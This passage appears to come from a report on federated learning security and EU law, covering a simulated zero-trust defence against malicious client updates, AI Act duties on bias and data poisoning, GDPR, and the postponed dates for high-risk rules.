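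*Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) simulated a system of this kind with 12 vendors. The system can require a suspicious client to prove again that its software is genuine, run more tests, or refer the case to a person. At the highest attack level, 20 per cent, it still accepted 18.7 per cent of malicious updates and rejected about 11 per cent of honest ones. With only about eight vendors in each round, people could review most of those rejections.

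### Duties under EU law

European law deals with bias, security and personal data in separate provisions. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, and Article 15 requires them to protect those systems against attacks, including data poisoning. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data secure and restricts the use of sensitive data such as health records and ethnic origin.

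In December 2026, the GDPR applies in full, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A keyboard's next-word model would probably not count as high-risk.

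The amendment also makes it easier to measure group fairness. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the amendment extends the legal basis under the GDPR for some processing of personal data to detect bias. A bank that relies on this must still protect the data it collects. If it uses secure aggregation, it may lose the evidence it needs to detect poisoning. Article 15 will require the bank to address poisoning from December 2027.
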